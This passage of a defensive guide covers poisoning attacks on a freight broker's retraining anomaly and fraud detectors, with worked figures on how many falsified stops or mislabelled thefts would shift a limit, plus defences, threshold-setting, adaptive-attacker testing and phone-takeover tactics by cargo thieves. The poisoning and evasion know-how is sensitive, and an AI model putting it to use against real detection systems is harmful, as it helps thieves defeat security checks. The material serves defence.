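The attack is much weaker if honest carriers supply some of the data, because their 20-minute stops pull the mean back. If the attacker falsifies a share $\nu$ of the stops, the new data average $\nu(m+15)+(1-\nu)\,20$. The mean stops rising when it equals that average, which happens at

$$m = 20 + 15\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

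| Share of stops falsified | Mean levels off at | Limit levels off at |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.3 minutes | 35.3 minutes |
| 5% | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| 20% | 23.75 | 38.75 |
| 50% | 35 | 50 |
| 62.5% | 45 | 60 |
| 100% | Never | Never |

If the attacker falsifies 20% of the stops, the 60-minute stop never passes, however long the attack continues. The attacker would need to falsify more than 62.5% of the stops for it to pass. With larger retraining steps, the mean would level off sooner but at the same value.

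Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this ceiling for detectors that score each record by its distance from the mean of the training data. Nelson and Joseph had shown in 2006 that such a detector is hard to shift if it never discards old data, because each new record then counts for less than the one before. If the stop detector began with 1,000 honest stops and kept everything, the attacker would need about 4,300 false stops to get the 60-minute stop accepted. If it always gave its history the weight of 1,000 stops, the attacker would need only about 1,670. But a detector that keeps everything is also slow to adapt to a real change of season.

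Kloft and Laskov tested their formula on recorded web traffic. It predicted that an attacker would have to supply 15.2% of the traffic to hide one attack. In simulation, the poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Across 20 kinds of attack, the predicted shares ranged from 5.5% to about 15%. The formula is evidently accurate for this simple detector, but it doesn't cover neural networks.

They also suggest switching off learning and restoring a safe version of the model when false alarms exceed a set rate, because a shifted model starts to flag honest records. This safeguard would fail for the stop detector, which has only an upper limit. As the mean rises, the limit rises with it, so honest stops fall further below the limit and false alarms become rarer. The broker should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in alarms as well as a rise.

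### One trailer or the whole fleet

A model trained on a single vehicle is much easier to shift than one trained on pooled data. If each trailer has its own model, whoever falsifies that trailer's data controls all of the training data and can raise the limit indefinitely. If 50 similar trailers share a model and one of them sends false stops, only 2% of the training data is falsified and the limit rises by just 18 seconds.

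Pooling loses information about what is normal for each vehicle. If a trailer that usually stops for 12 minutes stops for 33, that is unusual for the trailer but within the fleet's limit. A pooled model also has to allow for differences between honest carriers. If that forced the broker to widen the margin from 15 minutes to 30, a 45-minute stop would pass even if no one had poisoned the training data.

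Pooling also helps less on a rare route, where one carrier may haul most of the loads. One compromise is to give each trailer its own mean but keep it within five minutes of the fleet's. As long as the fleet's mean stays at 20 minutes, false data from one trailer then cannot raise that trailer's limit above 40 minutes.

### Two studies that disagree

Two experimental studies led by Moshe Kravchik at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested poisoning attacks on neural networks, specifically autoencoders that retrain on new data from a small water-treatment plant in Singapore. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) found the detectors hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) reported success in most of its tests.

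In both studies the attacker knows everything about the detector and wants to hide a later attack, such as reporting a falsely low water level so that a tank overflows. The detector is retrained only on data that raised no alarm, so the poisoned data must not raise one. The poisoned detector must also raise no false alarms on normal data, since these would alert the operator.

Interpolation, the simpler of the two poisoning methods, starts from a normal sequence of readings and moves it halfway towards the planned attack. If the detector flags the result, the attacker tries a smaller step. Otherwise, the detector retrains on the new sequence, and the attacker takes another step from there. The second method, back-gradient optimisation, works backwards through the training process to calculate how each false reading would change the trained model.

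| | Kravchik and Shabtai | Kravchik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks to hide | 10, taken from recordings | 7 of the same 10, recreated from normal data |
| False values | Mostly far outside the range seen in training | Changed by no more than the width of the normal range |
| Signals in the model | 2, or 4 in some follow-up tests | 3 or 4 |
| Readings per sequence | 2 | 2, 10, 20 or 30 |
| Result | None hidden at full size, 4 at reduced size | Interpolation succeeded in 25 of 28 settings, back-gradient in 20 |

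The size of the false values probably explains most of the difference. In one of the recorded attacks, the tank level read 1.81 on a scale where the highest value in training was 1. The later study recreated the attacks by altering normal data, which kept the changes smaller. The earlier study's tests on artificial waves also support this explanation. Neither method could hide a significant change above the wave's peak, but both could hide changes within its range.

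The number of signals doesn't explain the difference. Kravchik and Shabtai blocked three of their four reduced attacks by adding two related signals to the model, and recommend this as a defence. But the later study used the same four signals for two of those attacks, and with the shortest sequences, one or two false samples were enough to poison the detector. Adding signals may help, but the broker shouldn't rely on it, particularly if one modem sends them all.

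The later result applies better to freight, because a thief's false data usually lie within the normal range. A one-hour stop is ordinary at some warehouses, and 1 °C is the correct temperature for the salad. Gradual attacks were also the easiest to hide. At the usual threshold, it took only one or two false samples to hide two attacks that changed the water level slowly.

Kravchik and colleagues found three defences that add little overhead. On the plant's data, they could cut the alarm threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without adding false alarms, and lower thresholds made poisoning slower or impossible. Scoring 30 readings together instead of one at a time also made poisoning harder, and lowered F1 only from 0.846 to 0.828. They also ran two detectors, one on short sequences and one on long ones, and let either raise the alarm. On artificial data, hiding one attack took eight false samples against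 the short-sequence detector, five against the long-sequence detector and 62 against both together.

Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, considered an attacker who doesn't know exactly which detector is in use. False data designed for an autoencoder did not hide the attack from a different kind of neural network in any of the 70 settings they tried. But the data reduced that network's residual by a comparable amount, so a more persistent attacker might succeed. They also simulated a chemical plant, where the control system reacts to false readings and can shut the plant down before the attacker is ready. A broker's tracking system doesn't react to a false stop in this way, so it should be easier to poison.

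### When attack data enter the normal history

Falsified records can also enter the training data when an attack goes unnoticed. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to 11 detectors, using data from the same water plant. They either added attack readings to the "normal" training set, equal to 1% to 10% of its size, or added noise to some of the normal readings. The table shows results for six of the detectors.

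| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack data missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| Principal component analysis (a linear form of reconstruction) | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
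| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The F1 of the best detector on clean data fell by half, from 0.881 to about 0.440, when the researchers added enough randomly chosen attack readings to make up 1% of the training data. The isolation forest's F1 did not fall, probably because each of its trees is trained on only 256 readings, of which two or three would then be attacks. But it missed 42% of the attack data even when trained on clean data. Noise had little effect on any detector, though the researchers tried only one noise level.

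For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues randomly split the readings between training and testing. The added attack readings therefore often came from the same attacks as the test readings, sometimes only seconds apart. This overlap exaggerates the damage for a new kind of attack, but it is close to what happens when a thief repeats a theft that went unnoticed.

Stability in this test is also weak evidence of security against deliberate poisoning. The researchers didn't tailor their false data to any detector, and they cite earlier work in which carefully designed data distorted detectors based on principal component analysis. They also reset each alarm threshold using clean, labelled data, which a broker with incomplete records of past thefts may not have.

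### Fraud cases labelled as honest

A thief can poison a fraud model without falsifying any of its input fields if a past theft goes into the training data as an honest booking. This can happen when a shipper reports a loss after the retraining date, when staff close an alarm without investigating, or when staff accept a forged proof of delivery.

Suppose 20 past bookings combined a new telephone number with a late booking time, and 12 of them were thefts. A model trained on correct labels would give the next such booking a fraud probability of about 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. If four of the thefts were mislabelled as honest, the probability would fall to 8/20, or 0.4, and the booking would pass. Nobody would then investigate it, so if it was also a theft, it might be mislabelled as honest too.

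Some models store past examples and mix them into every update so that they don't forget older kinds of attack. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that if a stored example has the wrong label, the model relearns the error at every update and the damage accumulates. The paper is about computer networks, and published tests of this problem on freight bookings seem scarce.

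The broker can reduce these errors by using three labels: fraud, confirmed honest and unknown. A booking stays unknown until the receiver confirms the delivery, and the model trains only on the other two labels. This leaves fewer training examples and biases them towards customers who reply quickly. Staff should also check a small random sample of the bookings the model passed, because otherwise they would find mistakes only among those it flagged. When a theft is discovered, they should correct the booking's label and look for other bookings with the same telephone number or bank account.

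### Protecting the training data

The same delay can protect anomaly detectors. The broker keeps each trip's data out of training until the receiver confirms, through a contact the broker already had, that the load arrived complete. This keeps most thefts out of the data the detector learns as normal. But if confirmation and claims take a month, the detector spends the first month of every new season without any data from that season.

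Delayed acceptance doesn't stop a carrier that delivers every load while reporting false stops. The broker can use toll records or a hidden tracker to check a sample of the stops that came close to the limit. A driver who really makes the long stops would pass this check, so the broker should also ask why the stops were necessary.

A cap on each carrier's share of the training data works against both kinds of carrier. If no carrier can supply more than 5% of the stops, a single dishonest one can raise the limit in the example by only 47 seconds. The broker has to apply one cap to all registrations that share an owner, telephone number or bank account, since a thief with ten registrations could otherwise supply half the data. The cap discards good data from the largest honest carriers. It is also impossible to apply on a route with only two carriers, unless the model is also trained on data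 from similar routes.

Replacing the average of each new batch with its median takes almost no extra work. If the durations of honest stops are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five minutes, and 20% of stops are falsified, the learned value would level off at about 21.6 minutes instead of 23.75. The median gives no protection once the attacker supplies more than half the data.

A frozen reference model, trained on carefully checked data, can reveal a shift too gradual to notice from one retraining to the next. The broker compares each new version with this reference. For example, the broker could require a person's approval before the mean stop moves more than five minutes from the reference. If all the data were false, the fourth retraining would reach that point, with the limit still below 40 minutes. Genuine changes would also trigger reviews, and the broker would occasionally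 have to replace the reference with another carefully checked model.

A reference model is less useful for screening individual records. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) tests this on robot training data, using a cumulative sum of a frozen model's prediction errors. On one task, the screen separated aggressive poisoning from clean data with a score of 0.864, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.509 for poisoning designed to resemble clean data. The broker should therefore compare whole models as well as screening single trips.

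Automatic drift alarms, which signal that the data have changed, do not reliably detect poisoning. In *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of automated machine-learning methods for networks of connected devices, the alarms never coincided with records whose labels the attacker had flipped, and rarely with records to which the attacker had added noise. The test was strict and may not have counted alarms that came shortly after the false data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) is more encouraging, because some attacks that fooled a malware classifier worked poorly against the separate drift detector. But *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) notes that an attacker can choose when the data change, so a defence that waits to measure drift always reacts after the attacker has acted.

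A person reviewing drift can check which carriers caused it. If a new warehouse makes drivers wait, stops should lengthen for every carrier that delivers there. If only one carrier's stops grow by a minute or two each month, the broker should leave its data out of retraining until someone finds the reason. These reviews take staff time, and they are least reliable on routes with few carriers to compare.

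If poisoned data still get through, the broker must return to a model from before the attack began. In the 17-round example, going back three rounds would still leave a limit of 56 minutes. The broker should therefore keep old models and raw data for longer than a slow attack would take, and note which carrier and device supplied each training record. After a theft, staff can then remove all data from the source involved, retrain, and rescore recent trips. This requires storage and discards some honest data. The broker should start keeping source records before the first retraining because it cannot reconstruct them later.

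## Setting alarm thresholds and accepting or rejecting a system

Whenever the broker buys or retrains a detector, somebody has to set its alarm threshold and decide whether it is good enough to use. Both decisions depend on how many alarms the staff can check in a day. Falsified trips are so rare that most alarms will be false even if the detector is good.

### Alarm arithmetic

Suppose a large broker moves 10,000 loads a day and thieves falsify the data for two of them. The detector catches 95% of falsified trips and flags 1% of honest ones. The average number of alarms a day is

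$$0.95\times 2 + 0.01\times 9{,}998 \approx 102$$

Only 1.9 of these are real, or about one in 54. The false ones arrive every 14 minutes, day and night.

Suppose interference disrupts reception for 300 honest trucks, and all of them raise alarms. The other honest trips still cause about 97 false alarms, so 1.9 of about 399 alarms are real. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them takes 66 hours of staff time instead of 17.

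Staff who can't keep up will probably raise the threshold. But interference corrupts positions, so the affected trips may score much like thefts. The table assumes that ordinary false alarms score lower and mostly disappear first. To get back to about 100 alarms, staff would then have to exclude two-thirds of the interference alarms, along with about two-thirds of the real ones.

| Day | Thefts flagged | Thefts missed | All alarms |
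|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.9 | 0.1 | 102 |
| Interference | 1.9 | 0.1 | 399 |
| Interference, threshold raised | 0.6 | 1.4 | About 100 |
| Ordinary, threshold still raised | 0.6 | 1.4 | A few |

The last row is the most dangerous. There are few alarms and many of them are real, so the system seems to have improved.

A higher threshold also helps a thief who adapts to it. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) describes this trade-off and suggests changing the threshold at random, so that the attacker cannot rely on a high one. In the earlier drift example, an allowance of 5 metres and a threshold of 50 let a thief shift the track by 1,850 metres in an hour. Raising the threshold to 500 increases this to 2,300 metres, while doubling the allowance increases it to 3,650. A broker who needs fewer alarms should therefore try raising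 the threshold first, although a threshold of 500 would let a single jump of 505 metres pass.

Two falsified trips a day is a high estimate for one broker. According to Verisk, CargoNet recorded 547 incidents across all of the United States and Canada from July through September 2026, about six a day. If the broker had only one falsified trip a month, about one alarm in 3,200 would be real.

Even then, a quick check could be worthwhile. FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026) gives an average documented loss of $448,456 per theft through September. Spread over 3,200 alarms, that is $140 each, more than the cost of a ten-minute phone call but possibly less than the cost of holding a truck for half a day. The calculation assumes that the call prevents the theft, and a load of salad is worth far less than the average stolen load. *Optimal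 Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) similarly compares the cost of false alarms with the damage an attack does before it triggers an alarm. Because that damage varies over time, the broker might use a lower threshold while a trailer is parked than while it is moving.

### Why accuracy on recorded attacks misleads

In the same example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 9,998 of the 10,000 trips correctly, an accuracy of 99.98%. The detector that catches 95% of the thefts has an accuracy of only 99.0%.

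F1 and recall avoid this problem, but they still depend on where the test data came from. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) tests a detector trained to compare a car's GNSS movement with its measured motion. The detector flagged 0.86% of honest data in separate recordings from the main data set, but 12.6% at another location, where trees blocked part of the sky, with the same threshold. Four standard neural networks flagged 9% to 13% of honest data there. The detector still ranked attacks above honest data almost perfectly, so honest trips from the new location would probably have been enough to set a better threshold. But the honest and attacked data there came from separate recording sessions, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

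A detector with a high ranking score can also perform poorly at the threshold a broker would use. *IriSig-Spoof* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied counterfeit signals for Iridium, a satellite communications network. One detector, trained only on genuine signals, had a ranking score of about 0.97 out of 1 but caught only 52–59% of the counterfeit signals at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Other detectors, trained on counterfeits from one or two indoor settings, were nearly perfect in those settings but worse than chance in some others, even with the same transmitter. Adding a third setting to the training data largely solved the problem.

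*Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) reviews several GNSS detectors with accuracies of 96% to 98%, and one whose accuracy was only 44% on another data set. The F1 score does not measure how quickly a detector raises an alarm. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026), the detector with the best F1 took much longer to raise one than the proposed method.

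More varied recordings would help with all of this, but they can't show how a thief would adapt to a new threshold. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed the effect of such adaptation on a room-sized water-treatment plant in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016). A simple linear model with a cumulative-sum test caught every attack they first tried on the water's acidity. They then simulated an attacker who knew the model and the threshold. In less than three minutes, the attacker could push the pH below 5, acidic enough to damage the plant's membranes and pipes, without triggering an alarm.

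### Measures for an attacker who adapts

An attacker who always stays below the threshold has a detection rate of zero against every detector, so detection rates cannot show which detector is better. Urbina and colleagues instead measured how much harm such an attacker can do. For a threshold $\tau$, the measure is

$$D(\tau)=\max_{a}\ \frac{\lVert x^{a}-x\rVert}{\text{duration of the attack}}$$

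where $x$ is the true value, $x^{a}$ the false one, and the maximum covers every attack $a$ that raises no alarm. They plot $D$ against the average time between false alarms. The better detector is the one that allows less deviation for the same number of false alarms.

By this measure, tests that add up residuals did better than tests that score one reading at a time. In the plant's water tank, the single-reading test prevented an overflow only if the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The cumulative sum test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes, but that rate came from eight hours of normal operation, which would include only about three false alarms. In data from a large US water utility, modelling two closely related signals together also reduced the possible deviation if the attacker controlled only one of them.

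For position data, the broker can measure the largest displacement, in metres, that goes undetected. For bookings, it can measure the total value of the loads a thief could collect before the first alarm. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) suggests another measure, the probability that the attack pushes the system out of its safe range. In freight, that could be the share of simulated thefts in which the thief unloads the trailer before anyone responds.

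*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) defines hidden attacks as those that raise alarms at the usual false-alarm rate. A test of the software alone misses these attacks, so the broker also has to test whether staff investigate an alarm that looks like all the others.

Time to detection should run from the first false reading to when a person starts checking. An average over detected attacks would leave out the misses, so the broker should report the share of all attacks detected within 10, 30 and 60 minutes.

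The third measure is the smallest number of separately controlled sources that a thief has to falsify. Two feeds behind one login count as one source. If the thief controls every source, low residuals are not evidence that the data is genuine. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for their method.

### The acceptance test

1. **Fix the attacker's access.** From the earlier table of attackers, the broker lists the fields each simulated thief may change. The thief should know the model and the threshold. The broker also writes down the pass marks now, before anyone has seen a result.

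2. **Separate the data.** No vehicle, route or month should appear in both the training and the test data. *Self-Supervised Federated GNSS Spoofing Detection with Opportunistic Data* (2025) separates its phone data by drive and, in one test, also by phone model. A strict split wastes data, because a test vehicle's trips on a training route belong in neither set. A small fleet can run three tests instead, each holding out one factor.

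3. **Set the threshold on real honest trips, then freeze it.** Urbina and colleagues consider real data best for measuring false alarms and simulation best for trying attacks. The sample must be large enough. Twenty false alarms in 2,000 trips give a rate of 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

4. **Run simple attacks.** These include a sudden jump, a frozen position, a replayed trip, a constant temperature and silence. Testers can alter copies of stored data, or inject false records into the live feed with the written permission of the carrier and the tracking firm. Neither method requires anyone to transmit counterfeit signals. If the system fails here, it should go back to the vendor.

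5. **Run adaptive attacks.** For positions, the tester repeats the earlier drift test on stored trips and records the largest displacement that passes. Each new threshold needs a new search. Attacks on bookings must follow the validity rules from the start, since in FraudBench discarding invalid records afterwards made a weak model look safe. Small samples can mislead here too. If the system catches all of 30 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%.

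6. **Remove each source in turn.** The tester first blanks the source and then lets the attacker control it. When Sabir and colleagues removed the main comparison between GNSS and vehicle motion, F1 fell only from 0.954 to 0.928, but the share of attacked data that the detector missed doubled, from 4.3% to 8.8%. The drop might have been larger if the remaining inputs had not included some of the same information.

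7. **Record each result beside its pass mark.** The record should include the software version, the threshold and the data used, so that the broker can repeat the test after every retraining.

### A completed test for the Salinas load

The results below are invented. The system compares the position of the driver's phone with positions from the mobile network and the tractor's electronic logging device. The shipper packs a temperature logger with the salad, and staff confirm each pickup by telephone.

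| Test | Pass mark | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 honest trips | At most 20 with alarms | 17 | Pass |
| Position jumps 3 km, 50 trips | All caught within 10 minutes | Slowest 4 minutes | Pass |
| Driver's location app drifts just below the threshold | At most 5 km undetected | 2.3 km | Pass |
| Phone goes to Denver in another car, 50 trips | All caught within 90 minutes | Slowest 74 minutes | Pass |
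| The same, without the logging device's data | Warning that the check is unavailable | No warning | Fail |
| Phone goes silent at a truck stop, 50 trips | All caught within 30 minutes | None caught | Fail |
| Refrigeration unit reports 1 °C, salad at 7 °C, 20 drills | Receiver holds every load | 20 held | Pass |
| Thief controls the carrier's account, 20 drills | Staff stop every pickup | 18 stopped | Fail |

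The broker rejects the system. The missing warning is easy to add, but phones that stop reporting are harder to handle. The vendor adds an alarm after 20 minutes without a report. It catches all 50 cases, but the number of honest trips that trigger alarms rises from 17 to 63, because phones lose coverage in the desert and batteries run out. The vendor then suppresses the alarm if the logging device's last record shows the truck on its route. That brings the number down to 19, but the device may report only once an hour, so the slowest detection now takes 72 minutes.

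No version meets both requirements. For salad, the broker could reasonably accept 72 minutes and record the exception and the reason for it. For a $10 million server rack, it should keep the 30-minute requirement and either pay staff to check the extra alarms or add a hidden tracker.

In two of the 20 pickup drills, staff released the load after an email instead of making the call. These failures had nothing to do with the model. A driver has to falsify data from both the phone and the logging device to hide a diversion, but a thief with access to the carrier's account can supply both with one login. The call is then the only check left, so the broker has to retrain the staff and repeat the drills before using the system.

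### Handling silence and regional alarms

The software should compare a missing report with the device's own schedule and with reports from other trucks on the same road. If most phones lose coverage in one valley for 12 minutes, an alarm after 20 minutes is reasonable there. If only one truck stops reporting where the others continue, the dispatcher should call the driver.

Grouping alarms by place and time, as in the ship study, would reduce the 399 alarms in the interference example to about 99 separate ones and a single incident covering 300 trucks. Staff can then check the trucks in that incident against network positions or gate records, starting with the most valuable loads. The logging device is a poor check during interference, which can disrupt its receiver too.

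Staff should also look for trucks with a perfect track in the affected area. Interference would not disturb a false-location app or an edited track, so a clean record there may be suspicious, although some trucks will have better receivers. If the dispatcher has to raise the threshold, the change should apply only to the affected area and expire automatically.

### Confirming pickups and diversions

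Calling a saved telephone number is a weaker check than it used to be. In July, Verisk CargoNet (2026) warned that thieves were increasingly taking over carriers' software-based telephone systems. They can then make and receive calls on a carrier's verified number, so a call to that number may reach the thief, and they can sometimes listen to calls in progress. They also get into carriers' accounts on vetting platforms, sometimes by persuading a carrier to add them as authorised users.

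The confirmation should use a channel that the carrier's office accounts don't control, such as the owner's personal mobile number, saved from an earlier load. Dock staff can then compare the driver's licence and the truck's number plate with the details from that call. The broker won't have a saved number for a new carrier, so it may prefer a carrier it already knows for valuable goods.

Requests to divert a shipment after pickup need the same care. Verisk CargoNet's *Memorial Day cargo theft hit five-year high in 2025* (2026) describes thieves who avoid the broker's carrier-selection checks by redirecting a shipment once a legitimate carrier has it. It recommends verifying any change of route, delivery or contact through previously established channels. The broker should confirm a new destination with both the shipper and the receiver, using contacts from the original order. The driver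 also needs a way to verify the broker, because in some of the Chicago thefts an organiser posed as the broker's employee to redirect honest drivers.

These checks need enough staff on busy days. Verisk CargoNet (2026) analyzed five years of Labor Day periods and found that 71% of thefts fell on the Thursday and Friday before the holiday weekend or the Tuesday and Wednesday after it. Thieves who rely on deception need people to answer the phone and release the goods.

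If a confirmation fails, staff should hold the load at the dock, where stopping a theft is easiest. Holds will be common. An industry executive told FreightWaves that many companies that adopt identity checks find problems with 1% to 2% of drivers' credentials (*Criminals target freight with fake IDs, spoofed emails and stolen identities*). At 10,000 pickups a day, that would be 100 to 200 holds, presumably few of them thefts. The broker should measure the cost of false holds as well as false alarms. Each hold needs a deadline and a named person who can end it, and staff should not skip the confirmation call because a waiting driver is pressing them.

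When an alarm looks serious, and before anyone resets a device or corrects a record, staff should save the original signed messages, the temperature logs, the model's scores, the threshold in force, and the times of every call and decision. They should store the copy where neither the dispatcher nor the tracking firm can edit it. The police or an insurer can use the copy as evidence, and if the broker has to go back to an older model, the copy lets the broker retrain it from clean data.

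### Signs that a system is failing

*Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) points out that operators may become suspicious if false alarms suddenly stop. A careful attacker therefore makes sure the false alarms continue, so the broker needs to check which trips raise alarms as well as how many do. Injecting a simulated theft at an unannounced time each week tests the software and the staff together.

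| Sign | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms fall while traffic stays the same | Poisoned retraining, a broken feed or a muted rule | Rescore recent trips with an older model |
| Alarms stay at the usual number but concentrate on one carrier | An attacker imitating the false-alarm rate, or a faulty device | Compare that carrier's trips with toll or gate records |
| Alarms rise on a new route or phone model | Conditions missing from the training data | Measure false alarms on honest trips there |
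| Staff close most alarms within seconds | Too many alarms, or no useful action to take | Reopen a random sample |
| Muted areas and raised thresholds stay in place for weeks | Temporary changes without an expiry date | Restore the tested settings |
| More trips lack a second source | Lost coverage, an expired login or deliberate silencing | Repeat the tests without that source |
| Customers report thefts before the system does | Missed events or ignored alarms | Replay the saved data for each theft |
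| Staff miss an injected theft | A fault in the software or in the response | Find the first step at which nobody acted |
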